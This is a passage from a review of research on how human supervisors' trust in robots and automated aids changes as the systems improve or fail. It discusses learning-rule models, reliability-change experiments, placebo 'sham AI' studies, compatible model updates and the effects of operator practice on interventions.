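Strickland and colleagues suggest that some of these people may not have been trying to learn. Others may have had little reason to. The figure of 47 per cent comes from the "small drop" condition, where students who had heard that the aid was 90 per cent reliable could give that answer throughout and be right for 120 of the 160 ships. If a supervisor at the packing station does not update, and still thinks the arm is right 60 per cent of the time after it has reached 90, a fall in her interventions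 must have some cause other than growing trust.

The timing of a failure also tests equal weighting. If people weight all experience equally, a late failure should lower their estimate less than an early one, because it is averaged with more experience. Under the delta rule, a failure lowers the estimate by the same proportion, α, whenever it occurs. *How Can I Trust You?* reports that trust ratings fell by 31 per cent after an automation failure early in a drive and by 35 per cent after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the delta rule better, but the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a true difference of ten points in either direction.

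### Why a failure moves trust more than a success

Researchers often report that people lose trust in a machine faster than they gain it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. In each of 40 rounds, participants answered alone, saw the aid's advice, answered again, learned whether they were right, and rated their trust. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did.

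How much trust changed each time also depended on events outside the aid's control. Participants lost more trust after a failure when their final answer was also wrong, and gained more after a success when their first answer had been wrong. A packing supervisor who catches a bad grasp in time may therefore lose less trust in the arm than one who watches the bottle break, although the arm made the same mistake.

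The delta rule explains part of the asymmetry without assuming any bias. With α at 0.03, a supervisor whose estimate is 90 per cent raises it by 0.3 points after a success and lowers it by 2.7 points after a failure, because the failure surprises her more. If the robot does succeed 90 per cent of the time, successes are nine times as common as failures, so her estimate stays the same on average. Consistent with this, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), which modelled people's trust in a robot clearing a table, found that trust seemed to fall further after a failure when it had been higher beforehand.

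To find a true bias against failures, a model has to give the two outcomes separate weights. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, did this by modifying the beta-binomial model. Each success adds w_s to the count of good experience, and each failure adds w_f to the count of bad. If the robot's reliability *R* stays constant, trust settles at

R·w_s / [R·w_s + (1 − R)·w_f].

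If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles on average at R, the robot's actual reliability. Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure as an illustration. With those weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time settles at 78 per cent on average.

In a test of the model, 39 people steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The model didn't fit one group, whose ratings swung widely throughout, or four people who reported hardly any trust from start to finish.

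The larger weight for failures is evidence of a bias, but trust ratings are not probabilities. Someone who believes the drones are right 90 per cent of the time may still rate their trust at 78 out of 100 because they never give high marks. Fitting the model to such ratings would tend to produce a heavy weight on failures.

The bias also varies from person to person. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise a simulated formation of robots searching for survivors. They fitted separate equations for periods when the search went better or worse than its average so far. They classed 33 per cent of people as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, 8 per cent as the reverse, and 59 per cent as in between. Even in the middle group's equations, bad periods had nearly three times the weight of good ones.

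In the experiment reported in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust in the robot fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after the robot had failed. None of the rules described here predicts a rise after failures.

### Inferring trust from the supervisor's actions

Warehouse supervisors can't be asked to rate their trust in a robot after every grasp, so some robot researchers treat trust as a hidden state and infer it from what the supervisor does. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava had people supervise a simulated mobile robot as it took objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded with 97 per cent of the objects it could reach directly and 75 per cent of those behind an obstacle. In each of 71 trials, it either tried by itself or asked for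 help. When it tried by itself, the supervisor could let it continue or take over with a joystick. The human-robot team gained 3 points for an unaided success, lost 4 for a failure, and scored nothing for a takeover.

In the model, trust is either high or low. Its level affects how likely the supervisor is to take over, and what happens in the trial affects whether that level changes. A fitting procedure finds the probabilities that best explain the recorded takeovers. For objects behind an obstacle, the estimated chance that a supervisor lets the robot continue is 94 per cent when trust is high and 43 per cent when it is low. For easy objects, supervisors almost never took over at either level of trust.

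The estimates also suggest that task difficulty may matter. After a failure with an easy object, high trust turned low with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 after a failure with a hard one. A success with a hard object restored low trust with a probability of 0.64, while a success with an easy one had no effect. The direction is plausible, since a failure at an easy task is more alarming. But the numbers are rough, and the 0.64 has a standard error of 0.27 because supervisors seldom seemed to be in the low-trust state.

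A single action can greatly change such a model's estimate of a supervisor's trust. The estimated probability of high trust at the start was 0.82. By Bayes' theorem, that probability falls to 0.32 if the supervisor then takes over on a hard object and rises to 0.91 if she lets the robot continue.

Mangalindan and colleagues used the model in a second experiment with 18 people. The robot asked for help with hard objects unless the probability of high trust was above 0.73. The median team score was 84, compared with 69 when the robot never asked for help. The hidden state also rose and fell with the trust ratings that people in the first experiment gave after each shelf. Nobody gave a rating below 3 out of 10, however, so this relationship was largely untested at low ratings.

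A model of this kind can help a robot decide when to ask for help, but it can't show why a supervisor intervenes less. It attributes any change in takeovers on equally difficult tasks to trust, so it can't distinguish a supervisor who trusts the robot from one who has stopped watching. Mangalindan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by watching their participants in person and discarding data from six people for reasons such as inattention and constantly checking a phone. A company's intervention log would include such people, and the model would estimate their trust as high.

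A supervisor's interventions may in turn affect her trust. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 people supervise a similar robot while following a moving ball with a mouse, and asked them to rate their trust after every object. In their fitted model, each new level of trust is 0.92 times the old one plus an amount that depends on what happened. For a hard object and a supervisor whose trust is 7.4 out of 10, a success raises trust by about 0.2 points and a failure lowers it by 1.0. Taking over herself lowers it by 0.7, although she never finds out whether the robot would have failed.

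If takeovers lower trust, a supervisor who needlessly corrects good grasps could keep distrusting a robot even after it has improved. But supervisors may have lost trust first, when they saw the arm heading for an obstacle, and taken over as a result.

### Outcomes the supervisor never sees

Unlike the students in the ship experiments, most supervisors of robots don't learn the correct answer every time. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, point out that users often don't know how well an AI system performs, or find out much later, especially in military work. They had 53 people search images for soldiers with an AI's advice, in five sessions two days apart, and gave feedback only on the day after each session. Some participants received only a ranking as feedback. The best predictor of a person's later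 trust was the trust they had reported before the first image. Without it, their model explained 52 per cent of the variation in trust, down from 70. This may mean that people who see few outcomes hold on to their first impression, or only that some people habitually give higher ratings.

A learning rule can work correctly and still give a wrong estimate if the supervisor doesn't see every error. Suppose the packing arm gets 10 per cent of grasps wrong. Half of these errors are dropped bottles, which the supervisor sees, and the other half are crushed corners, which only the customer finds. If she counts every grasp without a visible problem as a success, the delta rule will bring her estimate of the arm's reliability to 95 per cent instead of 90, and more experience will not correct it. If retraining then stops the arm from dropping bottles but not from crushing corners, she will come to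 think it is nearly perfect. If she stops checking, she will see even fewer of its errors.

The ship experiments were simpler than most supervision in other ways. The aid's errors didn't depend on the type of ship, so students needed only one estimate of its reliability. A packing supervisor would need separate estimates for boxes and bags, each based on only some of the grasps. The students had no other task, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may temporarily stop updating and rely on their earlier judgment. No student saw more than 160 outcomes, a number a packing supervisor might see in a morning, so the fitted learning rates can't be converted into days or weeks of work. The aid's reliability changed in sudden jumps, while a robot that keeps training may improve steadily. Other experiments have tested steady improvement.

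A correct model of the supervisor's estimate would not be enough to predict her interventions. In the ship experiments, people accepted the aid's advice more often when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own judgment. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that after a period of low reliability, people's acceptance of the advice diverged from their estimates of the aid's reliability.

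## Experiments in which the automation gets better or worse

Experimenters can directly test whether people notice an automated aid improving by controlling how often it is right. In several such experiments, people did not trust the aid more when it was more reliable. In others, people said an AI had helped them when there was no AI. Most of these experiments used on-screen advice instead of a robot, but the participants, much like supervisors, had to decide whether to accept a machine's suggestions.

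### An aid that improves from 50 to 100 per cent

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had 98 people play geologists judging soil samples by colour. Each image was a mosaic of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, and participants had to say which colour was more common. An automated aid recommended an answer before each image appeared for 1.2 seconds.

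The 300 trials came in six blocks of 50. For one group, the aid was right 50 per cent of the time in the first block and improved by 10 percentage points in each later block, until it was always right. For the other group, its accuracy fell from 100 to 50 per cent. The researchers told participants that the aid's accuracy might vary from place to place, but participants never learned whether any particular answer was right. Every ten trials, they rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100.

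Trust declined in both groups. With the worsening aid, it held up at first and then fell. With the improving aid, it fell steadily, although this aid was perfect by the end.

Rittenberg and colleagues suspected that the improving aid had started out too poor, because it gave the right colour only half the time, as a coin toss would. They tested another group of about 50 people, whose aid was right 70 per cent of the time in the first block, 80 per cent in the second, 90 per cent in the third and always in the last three. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that automation should be about 70 per cent reliable before people start using it.

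The evidence for that threshold is weaker than it looks. Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the 70 per cent group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the first block, that group trusted its aid less than the earlier group had trusted the coin-toss aid, which is hard to explain if a poor start damages trust.

Participants also had little evidence to go on. Without feedback, the main sign of improvement was that the aid agreed with them more often. Suppose a person is right 65 per cent of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is right with probability *R*, then

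chance of agreement = 0.65R + 0.35(1 − R) = 0.35 + 0.30R.

Each 10-point improvement in the aid's reliability raises agreement by only 3 points, while chance typically shifts agreement in a block of 50 trials by about 7 points. Even a perfect aid would contradict her in 35 per cent of trials, and if she counted every disagreement as the aid's error, she would judge it only 65 per cent reliable. If her trust began higher than that, it could fall while the aid improved. A supervisor would have the same difficulty with grasps she cannot judge well herself.

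Changes in a robot's reliability can also be hard to perceive. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, reports that people's observations of these changes differed from what the underlying probabilities would predict.

### Accuracy and reliance can rise without anyone noticing

In the two original groups, participants' own accuracy followed the aid's reliability, even as their trust declined. Rittenberg and colleagues took this as a sign that participants relied on the aid in at least some trials, but they had not measured reliance.

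Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured reliance in the same colour task. Participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Reliance was how often they switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted their own. The researchers recruited 139 people online and excluded those whose first answers were right less than 56.7 per cent of the time, which left 40 people with an improving aid and 40 with a worsening one.

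This time, trust stayed flat in both groups. Final accuracy rose with the improving aid and fell with the worsening one. Switching rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the improving group and fell by about 3 in the worsening group. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust.

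It doesn't follow that people had noticed the change. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* on her own and switches in a fixed share *s* of disagreements, however reliable the aid is. If her errors are again unrelated to the aid's, then

final accuracy = p + s(R − p).

With p at 65 per cent and s at 50 per cent, her final accuracy rises from 57.5 per cent with the worst aid to 82.5 per cent with a perfect one, although she treats the aid's advice the same way in both cases.

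Even a rise in switching may not reflect greater trust. This person's first answer is correct in 65 per cent of her disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and in none of her disagreements with a perfect aid. People are often less sure of their wrong answers and so may give them up more readily. If she switches away from 60 per cent of her wrong answers and 45 per cent of her right ones, her overall switching rate will rise from about 50 to 60 per cent as the aid improves. That is about as large as the rise Holland and colleagues found, and it can happen without any change in her opinion of the aid. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare first answers that people held with equal confidence.

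A supervisor's interventions can likewise fall as the robot improves without her realising that it has.

### Feedback after every trial

A lack of feedback might explain why people's trust does not rise when an aid improves, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the colour task with 80 people who learned the correct answer after every trial. They expected trust to follow the aid's reliability, but it stayed roughly constant in both groups. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group did, even when it had become no better than a coin toss.

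Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, which had declined in the experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues. But trust was also stable in the 2024 follow-up, where participants received no feedback. Feedback may therefore not have affected the trend, and it certainly did not solve the problem.

This is puzzling, because students in the ship-identification experiments also found out the correct answer every time, and their estimates moved with the aid's reliability. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03, a person would close 78 per cent of the gap between their estimate and the aid's true reliability within a block of 50 trials. The results may differ because the experiments asked different questions. The students estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct, while participants in the colour task rated their agreement with "I can trust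 the automated system", which is not an estimate of reliability. The online workers may also have put less thought into a slider that came up 30 times.

Trust can recover in other settings. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave people advice in a simulated medical X-ray task that was first perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust, trusting behaviour and perceived reliability fell after the failures and then rose again. The recovery was similar whether the researchers presented the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. However, these participants only had to believe that the adviser had returned to a standard they had already seen, while a supervisor of a learning robot has to recognise a standard that the robot has never reached before.

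### Correcting the system

The supervisor of a learning robot also spends much of her time correcting its mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested how making such corrections affects trust. Their 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. In each photograph, a supposed AI had drawn boxes around the human faces it found. Some participants only marked the result as right or wrong. Others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this second group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and a 45-second pause made this more convincing.

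The researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance, so no AI was learning. They set accuracy to rise from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent, stay at 80, or fall from 90 to 80 to 70. Every participant saw 18 wrong images in all.

People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether it had improved, stayed the same or worsened. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors they correct better than correct results because correcting an error takes effort, while a correct result needs only a glance.

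In this experiment the researchers decided who would make corrections, so prior distrust can't explain the result, as it might in the robot study where trust fell after takeovers. But the people who made corrections also had to wait between rounds and had heard that the system would learn from them. Either could have lowered their trust, for instance by raising hopes that the system then failed to meet.

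Participants noticed the direction of change when asked about it. Those who saw accuracy rise from 70 to 90 per cent reported much more improvement than those who saw it stay at 80. Yet Honeycutt and colleagues found that the direction of change had no significant effect on trust. They measured trust only once, at the end, with statements such as "The system performs reliably". The total number of errors was the same in every condition, so a person rating the whole session would reasonably give the same rating in each. Similar trust ratings therefore don't prove that participants failed to notice an improvement.

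Among people who corrected the system, those who saw it improve were more likely than those who saw no change to agree that it had used their input correctly, although it had not used any of their input. A packing supervisor could likewise credit her corrections for an improvement that came from a new camera.

### First impressions over several days

The experiments described so far lasted a single session. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions, each two days apart. In each session, participants twice searched a set of 12 houses for the only one that met a list of requirements. They could search by themselves or ask an "intelligent system" for a suggestion, which they could check against the requirements before submitting it. The system's suggestions within a session were either all correct or all wrong,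 and the eight groups covered every possible order of good and bad sessions.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. People whose system was good only in the first of three sessions reported more trust, averaged over all three, than people whose system was good only in the last.

However, that average would differ even if first impressions had no special weight. Suppose trust starts at 50 out of 100 and moves halfway towards 100 after a good session and halfway towards 0 after a bad one. A good session followed by two bad ones gives ratings of 75, 38 and 19, an average of 44. Two bad sessions followed by a good one give 25, 13 and 56, an average of 31. The early success raises the average more because it raises all three ratings, while the late success raises only the last. Yet the person with the late success ends with far more trust.

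The study gives better evidence that trust can recover from a bad start. When one bad session preceded two good ones, trust rose after each good session. This result is more encouraging than those of the colour experiments, perhaps because people could see for themselves whether a house met the requirements. However, the trust results exclude the 26 participants who never used the system, so they don't cover people who dismiss a system without trying it.

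Participants again relied more on good advice than on bad. Those who looked at a suggestion submitted it 62 per cent of the time in good sessions and 15 per cent in bad ones. Even after two bad sessions, about 70 per cent of those who looked at good advice in the third session submitted it. They had little reason to trust the system by then, but they could check its advice against the house.

### Improvements that never happened

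People can also perceive an improvement that the machine did not cause. Researchers study this with *sham AI*, a kind of placebo in which they tell participants that an AI is helping them when none is running.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would read their stress from a webcam image and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty, but the puzzles came in random order. In their second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more puzzles with it, but they did equally well both ways. Afterwards, they still believed they had done better with the AI.

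An earlier experiment by Kosch and colleagues, with 255 people, also found no effect on the share of puzzles solved or on workload. The webcam story did not significantly raise expectations in that experiment, but a story about an AI that adapted to people's errors did. The effect of a description therefore depends on what people are told the AI will do and on whether they can compare working with and without it.

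Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower participants' expectations of an AI. The 64 participants identified letters that flashed on a screen while the AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress. The researchers told about half of them that the AI had previously worsened people's performance and made them more stressed. Both groups still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 other people read the negative description and also expected to be faster and perform better overall with the AI.

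The supposed AI had a tiny effect on performance. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average when they thought it was on and 611 when they thought it was off. Practice had a larger effect, cutting the average from 619 milliseconds in the first half of the experiment to 596 in the second. Kloft and colleagues separated the two effects by having about half the participants start with the AI "on". If everyone had used it second, it would have appeared to cut response times by about 30 milliseconds instead of 7. At the packing station, the retrained model always comes second, so the effect of practice could be mistaken for an effect of retraining.

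In the most recent of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions: a standard mouse, one with AI that predicted their movements, and one with AI that responded to a sensor under their other hand. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiments. Each cell gives the figure without the supposed AI, then the figure with it.

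| Experiment | Expected performance | Actual performance | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 21.1 → 24.4 puzzles out of 40 | 60.8% → 61.2% solved | 66.8 → 71.8 |
| Kloft and colleagues | 130 → 142 letters out of 200* | 89.4% → 90.1% correct | no significant difference |
| Von Felten and colleagues, predictive AI | 3.6 → 5.6 on a 7-point scale | 9.0% → 8.2% of clicks missed | 39.2 → 37.6 |
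| Von Felten and colleagues, sensor AI | 3.6 → 5.6 on a 7-point scale | 9.0% → 9.0% of clicks missed | 39.2 → 35.7 |

*Average of estimates from before and after the task.

None of the differences in workload was statistically significant, and in the puzzle experiment the average was higher with the supposed AI. The mouse experiment was too small to rule out a slight benefit. Its participants often praised the AI in interviews, calling the predictive version "smoother" and "faster", although their workload and usability ratings showed no significant benefit. One of them wondered, "Maybe I was just more practised," but nobody suspected that the AI was fake.

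Despite these results, merely announcing a better robot might lower a supervisor's workload, because a supervisor who expects an improvement can check less. The participants in these experiments had to solve the same puzzles or click on the same targets whatever they believed about the AI.

The evidence is mixed on whether such beliefs change what people do. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* describes an experiment in which 30 people played a card game that measures risk-taking, with and without a sham brain–computer interface. According to Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, people with high expectations of the technology made riskier decisions. However, von Felten and colleagues cite work by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice.

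Descriptions also affect people's attitudes toward robots. Kosch and colleagues recount a study by Paepcke and Takayama, who told some people that a robot's interface had many features and told others that it had few. People preferred the robot when its interface was described as having many features, although everyone used the same interface.

### Updates that change the pattern of errors

A real improvement can also do harm if it changes which suggestions are wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that people who work with an AI learn when to rely on it. An update may make the AI more accurate overall but introduce errors where users have learned to expect none, so the human and AI may perform worse together than before. They call an update *compatible* if it fits users' existing experience.

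The packing arm described earlier gets 2 per cent of boxes and 30 per cent of bags wrong, and it handles equal numbers of each. Its supervisor has learned to accept every box unchecked and to check every bag, and she stops 90 per cent of the bad grasps on bags. The table shows what happens after each of two possible updates if she keeps working the same way. For simplicity, it assumes that she never stops a good grasp.

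| | Old model | More accurate update | More compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes wrong | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Bags wrong | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| **All suggestions wrong** | **16%** | **9%** | **11%** |
| **Intervention rate** | **13.5%** | **4.5%** | **9%** |
| **Missed errors** | **2.5%** | **4.5%** | **2%** |

The more accurate update cuts the robot's errors almost in half and the supervisor's interventions by two-thirds, but she misses nearly twice as many errors. The robot makes more errors with the more compatible update than with the more accurate one, but most of them occur where she is checking.

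Bansal and colleagues found in three high-stakes domains that standard training methods do not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is to penalise new errors more heavily during retraining, where a new error is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In outline, the training software minimises

ordinary error + λ × new errors.

A larger λ makes the update more compatible but may make it less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty to each user, since people who have used an AI for different cases will have learned different things about it. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by an average of 12.7 per cent in one test, with wide variation. The "users" in that test were categories of people in a data set, such as husbands and wives, so it measured changes in the model's errors but not how anyone responded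 to them.

The choice of λ depends on how quickly a supervisor would notice the new errors. A supervisor who never checks boxes might not find out until customers complain, and a driver could have the same problem after a car's software update. If engineers can tell the supervisor which objects the robot has become less reliable on, she can change what she checks, and the engineers may not need to give up as much accuracy.

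### From screen tasks to robots

In these experiments, the researchers either controlled the machine's reliability or left it unchanged while claiming to have added AI. The results therefore show that people's trust can fail to rise when a machine improves, and that people can perceive an improvement when the machine has not changed. It is much less certain how often either happens to people who supervise robots.

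Participants in these experiments used the automation only briefly. Those in the colour task saw 50 trials at each level of reliability, while a packing supervisor who sees 400 grasps a day would see 2,000 from each weekly version of the robot, and might notice an improvement that is missed over 50 trials. The face-detection experiment took 14 minutes on average, so participants had little time to settle into a routine, and it could not show whether people stop checking after days without an error.

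The stakes were low too. In the 2024 colour experiment, participants could earn a bonus of two Canadian dollars for being right more than 70 per cent of the time, and finding the right house earned 25 pence. A supervisor who may have to clear up broken glass has more reason to watch for changes in the robot, though she may also be slower to trust it again after a mistake.

The tasks differ from robot supervision in ways that could make improvement easier or harder to see. In the colour task, the two shades in a mosaic give no clue to why the aid was wrong. A supervisor may see a robot's grasp slip off the neck of a bottle, and if the robot stops making that mistake, she may notice at once, without estimating any percentage. But she also has to keep up with a moving arm while her own skill at reading it is changing, whereas people's unaided accuracy in the colour task hardly changed over 300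 trials.

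## Experiments on how practice changes robot supervisors

Participants in the advice experiments only had to accept, reject or correct advice on a screen, so they had little to get better at. Controlling a robot takes more skill, and people are still improving after an hour. As they improve, they work faster and may take over from the robot less often, even if the robot does not change.

### Repeated trials with an unchanged robot

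Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, had 20 people guide a simulated robot through a 24-by-24-metre search-and-rescue arena to a trapped victim and back. Operators could drive the robot with a joystick, or click on a destination and let it drive itself. Ten of them used human-initiative control, in which only the operator could switch between manual and autonomous driving. The other ten used mixed-initiative control, in which the software could also switch when the robot was doing worse than expected.

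Each run included two disturbances. For 30 seconds, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor. For another 30 seconds, the operator had to judge whether pairs of rotated objects were identical or mirror images. Everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes beforehand and had to complete an obstacle course without a collision. They then did the same mission five times. The table gives averages for the first and fifth runs, along with the results of an experimenter with long experience of the robot, who did one run in each mode.

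| | First run | Fifth run | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-initiative control** | | | |
| Completion time | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Switches between manual and autonomous driving | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Share of time under manual control | 16% | 21% | 37% |
| **Mixed-initiative control** | | | |
| Completion time | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |
| Switches between manual and autonomous driving | 6.0 | 3.7 | 5 |
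| Share of time under manual control | 29% | 23% | 41% |

Both groups became about 10 seconds faster, a statistically significant gain of 3 to 4 per cent. If engineers had installed a new model between the first and fifth runs, they could easily have credited it with the gain.

Practice closed 60 per cent of the gap to the expert in one group and about half of it in the other. Chiou and colleagues conclude that people were still improving at the end of the experiment, which lasted about 75 minutes. They treat the expert's times as the best achievable, but this benchmark is rough because the expert did only one run in each mode and would not get the same time on every run.

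The number of switches fell by more than a third in both groups, but with so few people, this is weak evidence of a real decline. Only the fall under mixed-initiative control was statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. The share of time under manual control rose in one group and fell in the other, and neither change was significant. Counting takeovers could therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same operators than measuring time under human control.

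The expert switched more often than the practised operators and drove manually for about 40 per cent of the time, yet he finished sooner. So the operators who switched less were not becoming more like him. A skilled person may intervene more because they know when it will help.

These results also led Chiou and colleagues to reinterpret their earlier work, in which mixed-initiative control had sometimes performed better than human-initiative control. In the new experiment, the two modes differed by less than two seconds in both the first and fifth runs, and the researchers conclude that learning partly explained the earlier advantage. With ten people in each group, they could have missed a small benefit of mixed-initiative control. But the effect of practice was several times larger than the difference between the modes, so it could distort a comparison. When the same people try several modes,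 Chiou and colleagues recommend varying the order and testing no more than three.

### When novices and experts step in

Practice may also change how long a supervisor waits before helping. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics, and 5 experienced operators) to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. Each person could intervene once per tunnel system by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened.

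Novices intervened earliest. The intermediate and experienced groups waited until closer to the researchers' reference time, when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. Even experienced participants could intervene too soon, and one thought afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

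Most people placed their point near the robot, but the experienced operators were more consistent and directed the robot away from the trouble. In one scenario, novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow tunnel where it was liable to get stuck. Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward to see how well each intervention worked. The robot explored more ground after help from intermediate or experienced operators than it did alone, but not significantly more after help from novices.

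In one of the four scenarios, the robot did worse with human help than without it. It had no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants recognised this mistake. A robot driving smoothly in the wrong direction is harder to notice than a stalled one, because the supervisor has to know what it should be doing.

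Supervisors' confidence in their corrections was a poor guide to their skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

If practice teaches supervisors to wait, it will lower the intervention rate. Suppose the packing arm hesitates 100 times a day and would free itself within five seconds in 30 cases and within 15 seconds in a total of 60. A new supervisor who waits five seconds intervenes 70 times. After some practice she waits 15 seconds and intervenes 40 times, although the arm is no better. She misses no errors, but the 40 real stalls each last ten seconds longer, which adds almost seven minutes of stalled time a day. The log would look the same for a complacent supervisor who looks up late.

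However, Jiang and colleagues compared different people instead of following the same people from novice to expert. The experienced group had only five members and may have differed in ways besides experience. The researchers also treated each person's four interventions as unrelated observations in their statistical tests, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

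### Stricter with a competent robot

How often the robot fails also affects when people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people were less likely to miss a robot's errors when the robot was more competent. They had predicted the opposite. In *Trust in automation* and much later work, greater trust leads to greater reliance, so people might be expected to watch a competent robot less closely.

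The 60 participants stood beside a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it necessary. Without help, the arm would have placed 25 per cent of the 64 shapes correctly for half of the participants and 75 per cent for the other half. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full payment.

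The first two rows of the table give the rates that Wang and colleagues report. The other rows give the intervention rate, missed errors, sensitivity and criterion calculated from those rates.

| | Robot right 25% of the time | Robot right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected (h) | 88.7% | 97.2% |
| Correct placements corrected needlessly (f) | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Intervention rate | 67% | 32% |
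| Missed errors, as a share of all placements | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.42 | −0.31 |

Sensitivity was almost the same with both robots, so people could tell good placements from bad about equally well. The criterion was very different. People needed strong evidence of an error before they pushed the poor robot's arm, but they stepped in at slight signs of trouble with the good one.

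This is the opposite of what the formula for the best threshold gives. If needless corrections and missed errors are equally costly, the best β is one third for the poor robot and 3 for the good one. The participants' average rates imply a β of about 4 for the poor robot and 0.4 for the good one. The promised bonus made missed errors more costly than needless corrections, which would justify a lower threshold for both robots, but not a higher threshold for the poor robot than for the good one.

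Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. When the arm took a direct path, people stopped the competent robot with an average of 14 per cent of its path remaining, and the incompetent one with only 5 per cent, which leaves little time to prevent a mistake.

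Effort may have contributed too. The poor robot needed 48 corrections from each person and the good one only 16, and every correction meant pushing a robot arm. But people missed fewer errors in the second half of the session than in the first, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause. The number of needless corrections also varied widely around the average, so the criterion in the table may not describe a typical participant.

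The readability of the arm's motion made less difference than the researchers expected. Some participants saw *legible* motion, in which the arm exaggerates its path to show quickly where it is going. Others saw a direct path, or a misleading one that initially headed towards the wrong hole. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of motion on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary. Motion did affect timing. People corrected the competent robot sooner than the incompetent one when the motion was legible or direct, but not when it was misleading. With ten people for each combination of competence and motion, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit of legible motion.

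These findings make an intervention log harder to interpret in two ways. First, the robots' error rates differed by 50 percentage points, but the intervention rates differed by only 35. If one supervisor's criterion shifted in the same way as a robot improved, her intervention rate would fall by less than the robot's error rate. No participant saw the robot improve, however, so it is uncertain whether the criterion would shift. Second, misses fell during the session. A supervisor who learns to catch more errors will intervene more often even if the robot hasn't changed, which could make it look as if the robot had become worse.

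### Trust after repeated failures

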